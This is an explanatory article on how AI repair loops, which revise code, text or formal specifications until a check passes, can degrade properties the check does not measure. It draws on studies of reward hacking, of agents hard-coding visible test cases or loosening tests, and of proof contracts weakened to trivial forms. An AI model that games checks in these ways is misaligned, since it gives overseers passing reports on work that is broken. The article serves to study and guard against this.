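# How AI repair loops can lower the quality that their checks do not measure

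## What a repair loop is and what its check leaves out

A repair loop is a process in which an AI system revises an output, has it checked, and uses the result to revise it again. Programmers use repair loops to get code to pass its tests, and people also use them for essays, reading passages, documentation and specifications. The output being revised is called the *artifact*, and one revision followed by one check is a *round*. An artifact that fails its check at the start often passes by the end. It may not be better overall, though, because a check covers only part of what the user wants, and a revision can damage the rest without changing the check's result.

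### From first draft to stopping rule

Suppose a developer asks a language model for a small function that takes money out of an account and returns the new balance. The developer has written four tests. Withdrawing 30 from 100 must leave 70, withdrawing 100 from 100 must leave 0, and withdrawing 0 must leave the balance alone. Withdrawing "25" from 100 must leave 75, and here the quotation marks matter: the web form that supplies the amount sends text, not a number. The model's first draft reads:

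```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if not isinstance(amount, (int, float)) or amount <= 0 or amount > balance:
        raise ValueError("invalid amount")
    return balance - amount
```

The long line validates the input. It rejects anything that is not a positive number and any amount larger than the balance.

Next comes the check. A program runs the four tests, and two of them fail with the message "invalid amount": the withdrawal of zero and the withdrawal sent as text. That message goes back to the model as *feedback*, along with the current code and a request to fix it. In the first round the model, now in the role of *repairer*, changes `<= 0` to `< 0`, and the zero test passes. The text still produces the same error. In the second round the repairer takes the shortest way to get rid of it:

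```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    return balance - float(amount)
```

All four tests now pass. The *stopping rule* was to stop when every test passes or after five rounds, so the loop ends and the developer receives the function. The first draft would have refused to let a customer with 100 in the account withdraw −500 or 5,000. The new version allows both, and withdrawing −500 raises the customer's balance to 600.

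A more careful repairer would have converted the text to a number and kept the rest of the validation. Both versions pass the same four tests, so the loop's check could not distinguish the more careful one.

### Criterion, verifier and intended quality

The *criterion* is the stated requirement, here that four particular calls return four particular values. The *verifier* decides whether the artifact meets the criterion. Here it is a program that runs tests, but in other cases it is a second model or a person. The criterion and the verifier stand in for the *intended quality*, which is everything the developer wants from the function, whether or not anyone wrote it down. That includes correct sums, no negative withdrawals, and code that a colleague can follow.

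A verifier can pass an artifact that does not meet the criterion, which is called a *false acceptance*. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happened in an early repair loop for code. Their system wrote up to six unit tests of its own, used them to revise the program, and then submitted the program to a benchmark's official tests. Of the Python programs that passed the self-written tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, a similar set. Compared with the same model answering once, the loop raised accuracy from 80% to 91% on HumanEval but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP.

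The withdrawal function is a different case because it does pass the tests, so its verifier made no error. The function lost an *unmeasured property*, a part of the intended quality that the criterion leaves out. A more accurate verifier of the same criterion would also have accepted the function.

A check can be reliable and still not show whether a loop has produced the quality it was built for. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for producing English reading passages at a chosen level of difficulty. The model writes and edits the passages, while ordinary code averages four readability formulas and accepts a passage when the average falls inside a target band. A single prompt hit the band 21.1 to 31.6% of the time, depending on the model, and the loop hit it 92.5 to 98.8%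 of the time, in fewer than two rounds on average. The comparison is rough, since the single prompts wrote passages from scratch and the loop adapted existing ones. The formulas measure surface features such as sentence length and word complexity, and no reader judged whether the passages had become easier. Zhou and colleagues call their own figures "close to tautological" as a statement about difficulty, because the loop edits each passage until its readability average falls inside the band, which is also how its success is measured.

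They also foresaw that the easiest way to lower a grade score is to delete a hard name or a long number, so they added a second check that the source's names, numbers and keywords survive each edit. But an edit that turns a 20 percent increase into a 20 percent decrease still passes, because it keeps the number.

### Why every practical criterion is incomplete

Some properties are impractical to check in every round. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, ranks verification in five levels: deterministic checks such as a program's exit code, rules applied to text, slow evidence from the field such as a customer's response, a model's opinion, and a person's approval. Only the first two levels run immediately and unattended. Macedo classified fifty published loops by hand and found that 35 relied mainly on those two levels, 11 on a model's judgement and one on a person. Macedo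 takes this as a sign that the practice is maturing, which is partly justified because persuasive wording cannot change an exit code. However, the main check in most of these loops leaves out anything that only a reviewer or a month of use would reveal.

Other properties are hard to describe and even harder to measure. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) scored code readability automatically by having GPT-4 compute the fraction of variables whose names suited their context. Good names help a reader, but a function can have excellent names throughout and still be hard to follow.

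The tools favour whatever is easy to count. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide for users of its coding agent Claude Code, recommends deterministic criteria. One example is a command to bring a homepage's Lighthouse score, an automated rating of web pages, to 90 or above within five tries. Claude Code's `/goal` command, which keeps the agent working until a condition holds, further limits what can be checked. According to Anthropic's documentation, a separate model judges the condition from the conversation alone, without opening files or running commands. It therefore cannot assess a property that never shows up in the agent's own output.

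A check also leaves out properties that nobody thought of. Suppose the developer of the withdrawal function notices the loss and adds a fifth test, that a negative withdrawal must raise an error. The repairer puts the validation back, after the conversion from text to number. All five tests pass, but the function has a new flaw. It accepts the text "nan", which Python converts to a special value meaning "not a number". That value is neither below zero nor above any balance, so neither comparison rejects it, and the customer's balance becomes "not a number" as well. The first draft was safe from this by accident, because it rejected all text. A test for this case takes a minute to write once somebody has thought of it.

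Vendors advise users to state what must stay intact. Anthropic suggests including in a goal the constraint that no other test file changes, and OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* gives a sample command for making responses faster "without regressing correctness tests". Like the tests, these constraints protect only what their writers thought to include.

### How loops spread

Self-Refine helped make repair loops popular. It uses three prompts to have a single model write a draft, criticise it, and rewrite it in light of the criticism. The model repeats the last two steps until it signals that no more work is needed, up to a maximum of four rounds. Across seven tasks, from dialogue to code optimisation, Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over a single attempt. The method needed no training or labelled data, so anyone with access to a model could try it.

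Self-Refine raised accuracy in mathematics by at most 0.2 points because the model could not find its own errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, accuracy rose by more than five points. Madaan and colleagues also found that in tasks with several aspects of quality, such as inventing acronyms, one aspect could improve from round to round while another declined. They therefore scored the aspects separately and chose the output by balancing the scores, which works only for aspects that someone has listed.

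Reflexion gave the check a larger role. One component acts, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component writes a short account of what went wrong, which the system keeps in memory for the next try. Shinn and colleagues tested the loop with parts removed, using GPT-4 on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. A single attempt solved 60% and the full loop solved 68%. Without the tests the agent wrote for itself, the loop solved 52%, less than a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues explain that the agent could no longer tell when its program was right, so it kept making harmful edits. The result gave developers good reason to put a check in every loop, but a score on the benchmark's tests doesn't measure what happens to properties outside those tests.

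By 2025 developers were running coding agents in loops for hours. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley published a technique called "Ralph Wiggum", a one-line shell script that repeatedly feeds the same prompt to an agent. In April 2026 OpenAI built the idea into its coding agent Codex, and Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, described the feature as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. Claude Code followed in May. In June Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said "My job is to write loops". The same month the engineer Addy Osmani named the practice in a blog post, *Loop engineering*. He was more cautious than many who took up the term, and warned that an agent's "done" is "a claim and not a proof".

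It is uncertain how many projects work this way. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) searched 36,710 software repositories and found autonomous agent loops in 217, or 0.6%. It counted systems that start agents repeatedly on a schedule or after an event, so the figure excludes agents that only rerun tests within one session. The practitioners' writing it reviewed contained large claims of benefit but no systematic evidence for them. It also quotes one practitioner, André Lindenberg, who warns that a loop "satisfies the gate you wrote", not the broader goal behind it.

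OpenAI's *Build iterative repair loops with Codex* (2026) shows developers how to build a repair loop. In its worked example, Codex repairs three notebooks (documents that mix explanation with runnable code) whose instructions are out of date. Each round has three phases. In review, Codex lists problems without editing anything. In repair, it edits a copy, using that list and any problems the previous validation found. In validation, a program executes the notebook, and a model then judges whether it avoids outdated interfaces, whether a newcomer could run it, and whether the update preserved the teaching flow without deleting substantive cells. OpenAI says to stop when validation passes, the attempts run out, the list of remaining problems stops changing, or the next decision needs a person. It recommends the same pattern for medical dosing protocols, regulated documents and support articles.

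OpenAI includes the third question because it recognises that the requirements "can pull against each other". A repair that keeps a notebook runnable might remove too much of the lesson. However, the code gives the judging model little information for answering that question. The model receives up to 7,000 characters of the new notebook and the number of cells before and after the repair, but not the old text, so a page of explanation cut to one line still counts as one cell. The "before" count is also taken at the start of the current round, not the start of the loop, so a loss that the judge misses in round one becomes part of the baseline for round two.

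OpenAI staged the example so that the three notebooks pass after one, two and three rounds. The code withholds a pass until each notebook reaches its preset round. This is reasonable for teaching how to build a loop, but it is not evidence that loops converge.

### Goodhart's law without training

The problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the underlying observation about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the shorter wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant state the law in a form that closely fits repair loops. Every possible state *s* has a true value *G*(*s*) and a proxy value *M*(*s*). Whoever is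 in charge cannot act on *G* directly, so they accept any state for which *M*(*s*) is at or above a threshold *c*. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between *M* and *G* collapse.

In the withdrawal example, *s* is a version of the function, *M* is the number of tests it passes, and *c* is four. Among a competent model's first attempts, passing all four tests may well correlate with sensible validation. The correlation is likely to be weaker among versions written after two rounds of trying to silence an error message that the validation produced.

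Much of the discussion of Goodhart's law in AI concerns training, in which a score changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A repair loop leaves the weights unchanged but still pushes the work towards passing the check, partly through feedback and partly through selection. The feedback is an error message that enters the next prompt and directs the next edit at whatever caused the error. In Claude Code's `/goal`, when the judging model does not approve the work, its explanation becomes guidance for the agent's next turn. Selection occurs because the loop stops at the first version that passes and keeps it. This would happen even if the edits were random, and the loop would keep that version regardless of why it passed.

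Each round of a loop rewrites the previous round's output, so anything lost in one round is missing at the start of the next. Once the validation is gone from the withdrawal function, no feedback prompts the repairer to restore it, because no test fails without it. Whether the repairer can still see the deleted code depends on the loop's design. Self-Refine puts all earlier drafts and feedback into the prompt, so the repairer can still read the deleted lines. A Ralph loop starts each round with an empty context and the current files, so the validation survives only in the version history, if at all.

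## Four different ways a passing result can be worse

The withdrawal function got worse because none of its four tests covered negative amounts. Other loops go wrong even though the criterion is complete, and some go wrong because the loop has changed the criterion. It helps to separate the four causes because each needs a different remedy.

*Omission*, the cause in the withdrawal example, means that the criterion leaves out a property. *Verifier error* means that the verifier accepts a result that doesn't meet the criterion. For example, a language model might read the code instead of running it and wrongly report that withdrawing "25" returned 75. *Plain damage* means that the repairer breaks something, whatever the criterion is. A model that retypes a 300-line file to change one character may accidentally leave out an unrelated function. A *rewritten criterion* is possible when the loop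 is allowed to edit the requirement that its verifier applies. Instead of converting the text to a number, the repairer could make the failing code pass by changing the fourth test to require that "25" raise an error.

### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Test that identifies it | Would a perfect verifier remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The artifact meets the original criterion on careful re-examination but has lost something else, and the same repairer loses it less often when nobody asks it to meet that criterion | No |
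| Verifier error | A more accurate verifier applies the same criterion and rejects the artifact | Yes |
| Plain damage | The same repairer causes the same loss just as often when it revises without the criterion | Only where the criterion covers what broke |
| Rewritten criterion | The artifact passes the edited criterion and fails the original | Not unless someone also locks the criterion |

A perfect verifier never errs about whether an artifact meets the criterion as written, so it rules out verifier error by definition. It catches a deleted function if a test calls that function, so plain damage can remain only in unmeasured properties. It can't detect a problem when the criterion has been rewritten, because the artifact does meet the new version, but locking the criterion prevents this. Only omission is certain to remain when the verifier is perfect and the criterion is fixed, and a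 theorem on omitted attributes gives conditions under which the loss outweighs the gain.

The control for plain damage compares rates over many runs. It cannot show why one particular line disappeared from one particular program.

Manheim and Garrabrant instead sort Goodhart effects by how optimisation breaks the link between proxy and goal. In their regressional type, selecting for a high score also selects for noise in the score, which covers much of verifier error. Their example of a teacher who changes the grades resembles a rewritten criterion. Omission can show up as their extremal type, in which a proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in the unusual cases that strong selection reaches. Plain damage has no counterpart in their scheme because it can happen without optimisation.

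### Verifier error and omission in one experiment

The clearest side-by-side measurements of verifier error and omission come from model training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted items such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease. A second model, the training verifier, marked each item as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of items met.

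They ran the training with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and again with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in the reward. On answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical items and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong verifier agreed on 92.1% of both.

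Since the questions, rubrics and arithmetic were identical, any gap between the reward and the panel's score had to come from the verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked it at checkpoints 25 training steps apart, using what they call the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate at checkpoint *t* = Σ(*w* × *N* × *J*) ÷ Σ(*w* × *N*)

*N* is 1 for an item that the training verifier credits at checkpoint *t* but did not credit at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. *J* is 1 if all three panel members reject the item, and *w* is the item's weight. The sums run over every item of every question. If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted items and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because an item does not count as rejected if the panel splits on it.

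Under the weak verifier, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger models (14 and 32 billion parameters) trained on the medical questions with the weak verifier, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

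Part of that rise may come from the verifier's ordinary mistakes. Once a model stops improving, it earns few new credits, and these mistakes account for a larger share of those credits. The rate can then climb even if the model has become no better at misleading the verifier. But other evidence shows that the answers did get worse. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained under the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained under the strong verifier kept nearly all of its gain.

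Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited items into three kinds. In 36%, the item had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the precise claim.

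The strong verifier removed most of this error, but a different problem remained. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained under the strong verifier with those of the original model, once with the rubric and once without. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The same three judges made both comparisons, so a mistake by the training verifier cannot explain the reversal, which happened because the rubric had left something out.

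On a seven-point scale, the judges' scores for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, while factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Their scores for overall quality fell by about one point. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. Over the same training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, which left more room for both required facts and false ones.

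The size of the reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions. When comparing answers without a rubric, the judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. On HealthBench questions, the same trained model lost only 0.24 points of overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues validated the panel against human experts on single rubric items, but not on its preferences between whole answers.

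A verifier's errors can add to the harm caused by what it doesn't check. Replacing the weak verifier with the strong one cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

Because a panel is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues devised a second measure that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the model's instructions, let it write answers, and computed the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The *self-internalisation gap* is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) without the rubric, minus the average with it. It is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model's answers without the rubric become more like its answers with it. Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. In the weak-verifier runs, the gap and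 the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, while the training verifier's score kept rising until the end or nearly the end. However, the gap cannot be used to detect omission, because it is measured against answers written to satisfy the rubric. In the strong-verifier medical run, the gap kept closing, but judges without the rubric still preferred the original model.

These results come from training, where hundreds of steps over thousands of questions apply far more pressure than a few rounds of revision on one artifact, so the percentages don't show how often repair loops go wrong. Developers can still use the same method on a loop. They can find verifier error by having a better verifier grade the final artifact against the same criterion. Judges who aren't given the criterion can then compare that artifact with the first draft to find what the criterion omits. Verifiers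 in loops probably make the same kinds of mistakes as those in training, since grading rubric items is the same task in both.

There is also evidence that selecting among a model's outputs at the time of use can do harm, even without any training. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined robot controllers that generate *N* candidate actions and carry out the one with the highest predicted reward. With a perfect verifier, generating more candidates raised safe task completion from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut safety violations from 10.3% to 4.5%. With a verifier that misestimated how strongly the robot responds, safe completion in one group of tasks fell from 82% to 70% as *N* rose from 30 to 75. That group was chosen because it shows the effect clearly, so the drop is an example, not an average. A repair loop's stopping rule selects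 in a similar way, but among successive revisions instead of independent candidates.

### Repairs that break correct work

Plain damage is easiest to see when the original was correct. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had language models translate problems in logic, constraint solving and planning from English into formal specifications that a solver can run. A specification can run and still describe the wrong problem, and then the solver returns no error message to learn from. A common solution is to have the model review its own work. In the comparison condition, the model had one round to look for mistakes in a specification that ran and rewrite it based on its own diagnosis.

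That one round broke 1,006 of the 8,559 specifications that had been correct, a damage rate of 11.8%. No score rewarded the model for changing them. It found faults that did not exist, and in a sample of the logic tasks, self-review objected to 90.6% of the specifications that were already correct. Self-review did raise accuracy on the constraint problems, where many first drafts failed to run, but across all runs it broke more specifications than it fixed.

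Vaccarino and colleagues' own system, DRAGO, broke 110 of 8,528 correct specifications, or 1.3%. It detects faults with fixed rules and extra solver runs instead of relying on a language model to find them. These can show, for example, whether a planning specification declares as many objects as the problem mentions, or whether the premises of a logic problem contradict each other. A language model still writes the repair, but a gate accepts the new version only if it runs, lowers the weighted count of detected faults, and does not worsen the solver's result.

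Both the diagnosis and the gate contributed to the improvement from 11.8% to 1.3%. Even the fixed rules flagged 42.6% of the correct logic specifications. The gate then rejected 94.6% of the proposed rewrites that would have broken a right answer. But a gate helps little when the diagnosis is poor. When Vaccarino and colleagues added their gate to self-review, accuracy rose by only 1.1 points on average, and DRAGO still did better in 16 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

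A perfect verifier would have prevented all of this damage by passing the correct specifications unchanged, because correctness was the only criterion in these tasks. DRAGO's rules are less complete, and they don't catch a missing constraint when the specification still runs cleanly.

Models also damage work when they have no check to satisfy. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) gave 19 models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger into files by type of expense and merging them back. After 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted about a quarter of the documents' content on average. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models returned it essentially intact. These models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better. The design is still valuable as a control for separating plain damage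 from omission, because the models revise without a check to satisfy.

### When the loop writes its own criterion

Tests and rubrics usually come from outside the loop, but in formal verification the loop often writes the criterion, a *contract* for each function. Lines beginning with `requires` state what the function may assume about its input, and lines beginning with `ensures` state what it must deliver. A proof tool then tries to prove that the code fulfils the contract for every permitted input. A successful proof covers far more inputs than any set of tests can, but it is less informative when the contract is weak.

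Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, use the example of a function that finds the first position of a value x in an array of length n and returns −1 if x does not occur. A full contract states that the element at the returned position equals x, that no earlier element does, and that −1 means x is absent. After several failed proofs, a repairer might cut this down to two lines:

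```c
ensures \result >= -1;
ensures \result < n;
```

`\result` stands for the returned value. A correct search function satisfies both lines, but so does a function whose entire body is `return -1;`, because n is never negative. The proof for that function is trivial and valid. Wang and colleagues call this kind of contract *shell-only*. It limits the range or form of the output, or rules out memory errors, but no clause ties the output to the task.

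The extreme case is the empty contract `ensures true`. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that OpenJML, a proof tool for Java, accepts it. One way to grade a contract is to break the program on purpose and count how many broken versions fail the proof. In an example from *Spec-Harness* with 33 broken versions of a small function, the empty contract scored 0.09 and an exact contract scored 0.94. A contract written by a language model scored 0.36, although OpenJML had accepted it without errors.

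Wang and colleagues' system, VeriGen-C, takes an English requirement and writes C code and its contract together. When a proof fails, the system diagnoses the failure and at first repairs only the contract, with instructions to preserve the requirement's content. It may rewrite the code and contract together only after at least two attempts to repair the contract alone, and only if the evidence suggests that the code's structure blocks the proof. For comparison, Wang and colleagues switched off the diagnosis and sent every failure straight to a joint rewrite. A separate checker then compared each proved contract with the English requirement.

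| Benchmark (tasks) | With diagnosis: proved | With diagnosis: matched | Without diagnosis: proved | Without diagnosis: matched | Without diagnosis: shell-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM-Bench (70) | 61 | 56 | 58 | 9 | 46 |
| HumanEval-X (164) | 95 | 73 | 80 | 39 | 36 |
| LiveCodeBench Lite (201) | 142 | 118 | 128 | 54 | 58 |

On FM-Bench, a set of precise function descriptions, the version without diagnosis produced 58 artifacts that passed the proof tool, almost as many as the version with diagnosis. Only 9 of the 58 still matched the requirement, and even that standard is lenient, because the checker accepts a contract that covers just one branch of the requirement.

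However, the FM-Bench contrast looks too large for repair alone to explain. Wang and colleagues report that 13 of the full system's 61 passes on that benchmark came after a repair. The other 48 passed at the first attempt, and at least 43 of those must have matched the requirement. The version without diagnosis generated its first drafts the same way, so it should have started with a similar number of good ones and kept them. Something else may have differed between the runs. On the other two benchmarks, which do not have this problem, the shell-only share of proved artifacts rose from under 10% to about 45%. That is a more reliable estimate of the harm from unrestricted rewriting.

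A better proof tool would not help, since all of these proofs were sound. A contract can also be weak from the start, without a loop weakening it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an existing system that generates programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof tool. On HumanEval, the tool accepted 99.1% of the samples, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no `ensures` line, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. The example in the system's prompt had no `ensures` line either, so the omission was by design. Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires such a reference, yet 11 to 15% of its proved programs still failed hidden tests. To illustrate how this can happen, they give a condition named `MaxCorrect`, which is supposed to define a list's maximum but is satisfied by any non-negative number, so a function that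 returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

Locking the criterion would prevent a loop from weakening it, but sometimes the criterion itself is wrong. *FormalFixer* (Yu and Zhang, 2026) repairs chip designs together with their assertions, the formal statements that a proof tool checks. One faulty assertion in its examples requires an adder to signal a carry when the sum exceeds 256, although the correct threshold is 255. A loop that could not change this assertion could pass only by breaking a correct design. FormalFixer therefore keeps the original written specification as the authority, adds clarifications without overwriting it, and repairs the assertions to agree with it.

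*AuXSpec* (2026) instructs its repairer to give up rather than weaken a specification. If the only version that compiles would change the meaning, the repairer must return the text unchanged and mark it "no-faithful-repair". The instructions also list edits that look technical but count as weakening, such as restricting a claim about all values to a range not given in the problem.

### Cases that fit more than one cause

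Code written to fit the visible tests is hard to classify because the cause depends on what counts as the criterion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built other agents to a written requirement and could try them on a set of development cases. Eleven runs finished development with a score of at least 90 but then averaged 9.9 on cases that the builders had not seen. One of these runs had hard-coded its two development cases. If the criterion were only to pass the development cases, the verifier would have been right and the cause would be omission. But a criterion here means the stated requirement, which did describe what the unseen cases tested, so the development cases were a poor verifier and the cause is verifier error. The withdrawal function remains a case of omission because its developer stated nothing beyond four tests. The distinction matters in practice because more test cases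 would have exposed the *AgentSWE* failures, whereas the developer of the withdrawal function first has to think of negative amounts.

*Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that were asked to build a software library. When the tests were available during the work, the agents put the tested behaviour directly into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. Without the tests, they built too little of the library. Passing the demo is again verifier error by the strict definition, because the request specified the library. The tests measured the demo's behaviour accurately but did not check whether it came from the library.

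An agent can also get a passing result by changing the tests, for example by loosening assertions, updating expected outputs or marking tests to be skipped. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists this separately from fitting code to visible tests. Both produce the same passing report, but a comparison with the original test files reveals only the changed tests. It is unknown whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), a large comparison of code changes made with and without agents, found that agents more often add assertions when they modify tests, but its data were not enough to answer this question.

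For contracts, *DafnyCert* (2026) defines a specification as weak if two implementations can both be proved against it yet return different outputs for the same valid input. This definition identifies a weak specification but not how it became weak. The specification of IronFleet, a distributed system with machine-checked proofs, did not require each request to take effect exactly once, although the code guaranteed it. A repair loop could remove that guarantee from the code and every proof would still pass, just as if the loop had deleted the requirement from the specification. Comparing the loop's products with each other does not solve the problem, because a mathematical model and the code that implements it can agree exactly while both omit the same requirement from the original request, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *ORSMT*.

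Some failures appear only when somebody else works on the artifact. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that had to make the scheduling module CronTab work under Python 3. Its change passed the tests for that task and the next one, but the agent had fixed only the places those tests exercised and left names undefined elsewhere in the module. When a later task was to make "sun" work as the end of a weekday range, 8 of 10 tests failed because of the undefined names, in code unrelated to the new task. The same agent solved that task when the human developer's earlier change was in place instead.

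## Why an incomplete check can lower overall quality

Even with a perfect verifier and a locked criterion, a repair loop can lose properties that the criterion omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, maximizing a partial score drives every unscored property to its lowest level, and that the loss can outweigh the gain. The paper models a person who gives a robot a goal, without language models or rounds of revision, so how much the result implies for repair loops depends on how well its premises fit them.

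### The four premises

1. A person values several attributes of a result. A state *s* lists the level of each one, and the person's overall utility *U*(*s*) rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. For a program, the attributes might be correctness, speed, security and readability.
2. The attributes share a limited resource. A state is feasible only if its cost *C*(*s*) is at most 0, and the cost rises with every attribute. Once the resource runs out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor, below which it cannot fall.
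3. The score rewards only some of the attributes. It rises with each of those and ignores the rest.
4. The robot optimises to the end. It may take any route through feasible states, but its score must approach the highest feasible value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the score. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The shared resource is users' limited attention.

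The four attributes, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, cannot go below 0 and must satisfy *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*² ≤ 100. Utility is *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, but the score is only *a* + *b*. The table shows one possible route from a draft that is stronger in the unscored attributes, *c* and *d*.

| State (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) | Limit used | Score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 5, 5), the draft | 68 | 6 | 16 |
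| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 100 | 12 | 19.48 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 100 | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), the scored optimum | 100 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The early rounds help because the draft uses only 68 of the 100 units, so the robot can raise *a* and *b* to 5 without lowering *c* or *d*. This gives the highest utility that the limit allows. After that, the robot can raise *a* and *b* only by lowering *c* and *d*. A small increase in *a* requires *c* to fall by *a*/*c* times as much, which is the same amount at (5, 5, 5, 5) and seven times as much at (7, 7, 1, 1). The robot continues because the score does not measure the losses in *c* and *d*. Raising the score by the last 0.14 points lowers utility by 1.86 points.

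Utility can rise at first even without unused resources. A draft at (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) already uses the whole limit, but a small increase in *a* lowers *c* by less than half as much, so utility rises. Once the scored attributes exceed the neglected ones, raising them further lowers utility.

### What the two theorems establish

Theorem 1 shows that if the score is continuous and rises with each scored attribute, and the optimisation settles at a state *s*\*, then every unscored attribute *m* is at its floor *f*ₘ in that state (*s*\*ₘ = *f*ₘ).

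To prove this by contradiction, suppose that some unscored attribute *m* is above its floor at *s*\*. Lowering *m* by a small amount ε frees some of the shared resource, which we can use to raise a scored attribute by a small amount δ. The new state is feasible and has a higher score, so *s*\* cannot be the maximum.

The theorem allows the final draft to be better overall than the first. For example, a draft at (2, 2, 3, 3) has a utility of 10 for the person, and full optimisation raises it to 14.14 even though both unscored attributes fall to zero.

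Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore proved a second theorem, which gives conditions under which complete optimisation can end with arbitrarily low utility. It requires the set {*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*} to be compact (closed and bounded) for every utility level *u*, so going far enough in any direction makes the state either infeasible or worse than *u*. If this holds, then for any *u*, any such partial score and any unscored attribute *m*, there is a level *B* such that whenever the floor *f*ₘ is below *B*, complete optimisation ends with utility at or below *u*. Conversely, without compactness, there is at least one partial score and one route for which this result fails.

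The argument again relies on lowering *m* a little further to raise a scored attribute. Compactness guarantees that among all feasible states with utility of at least *u*, one has the highest score. If the floor permits this trade from that state, the new score is higher than any score available at utility *u* or better, so a robot that maximises the score must end up below *u*.

The four-attribute example cannot show such unlimited loss because its floors are at zero, but a smaller example in the philosopher Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* can. Utility is *x* + *y*, the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the score counts only *x*. With a floor of 0 for *y*, optimisation ends at *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, a utility of 4.25. With a floor of −10, the robot gives up ten points of *y* to gain 0.07 of *x*, ending at *x* = 4.32 and *y* = −10, a utility of −5.68.

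### When the result is worse than the draft

Neth objects that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. Even when the condition holds, a floor can protect the person, as it did for the draft at (2, 2, 3, 3). The condition also excludes any utility with a lower bound. If the worst possible rating is 1 out of 10, every feasible state is rated at least 1 however low its attributes go, so the set of states with at least that rating is unbounded in that direction. Yet optimising only some of the attributes that determine the rating can obviously lower it.

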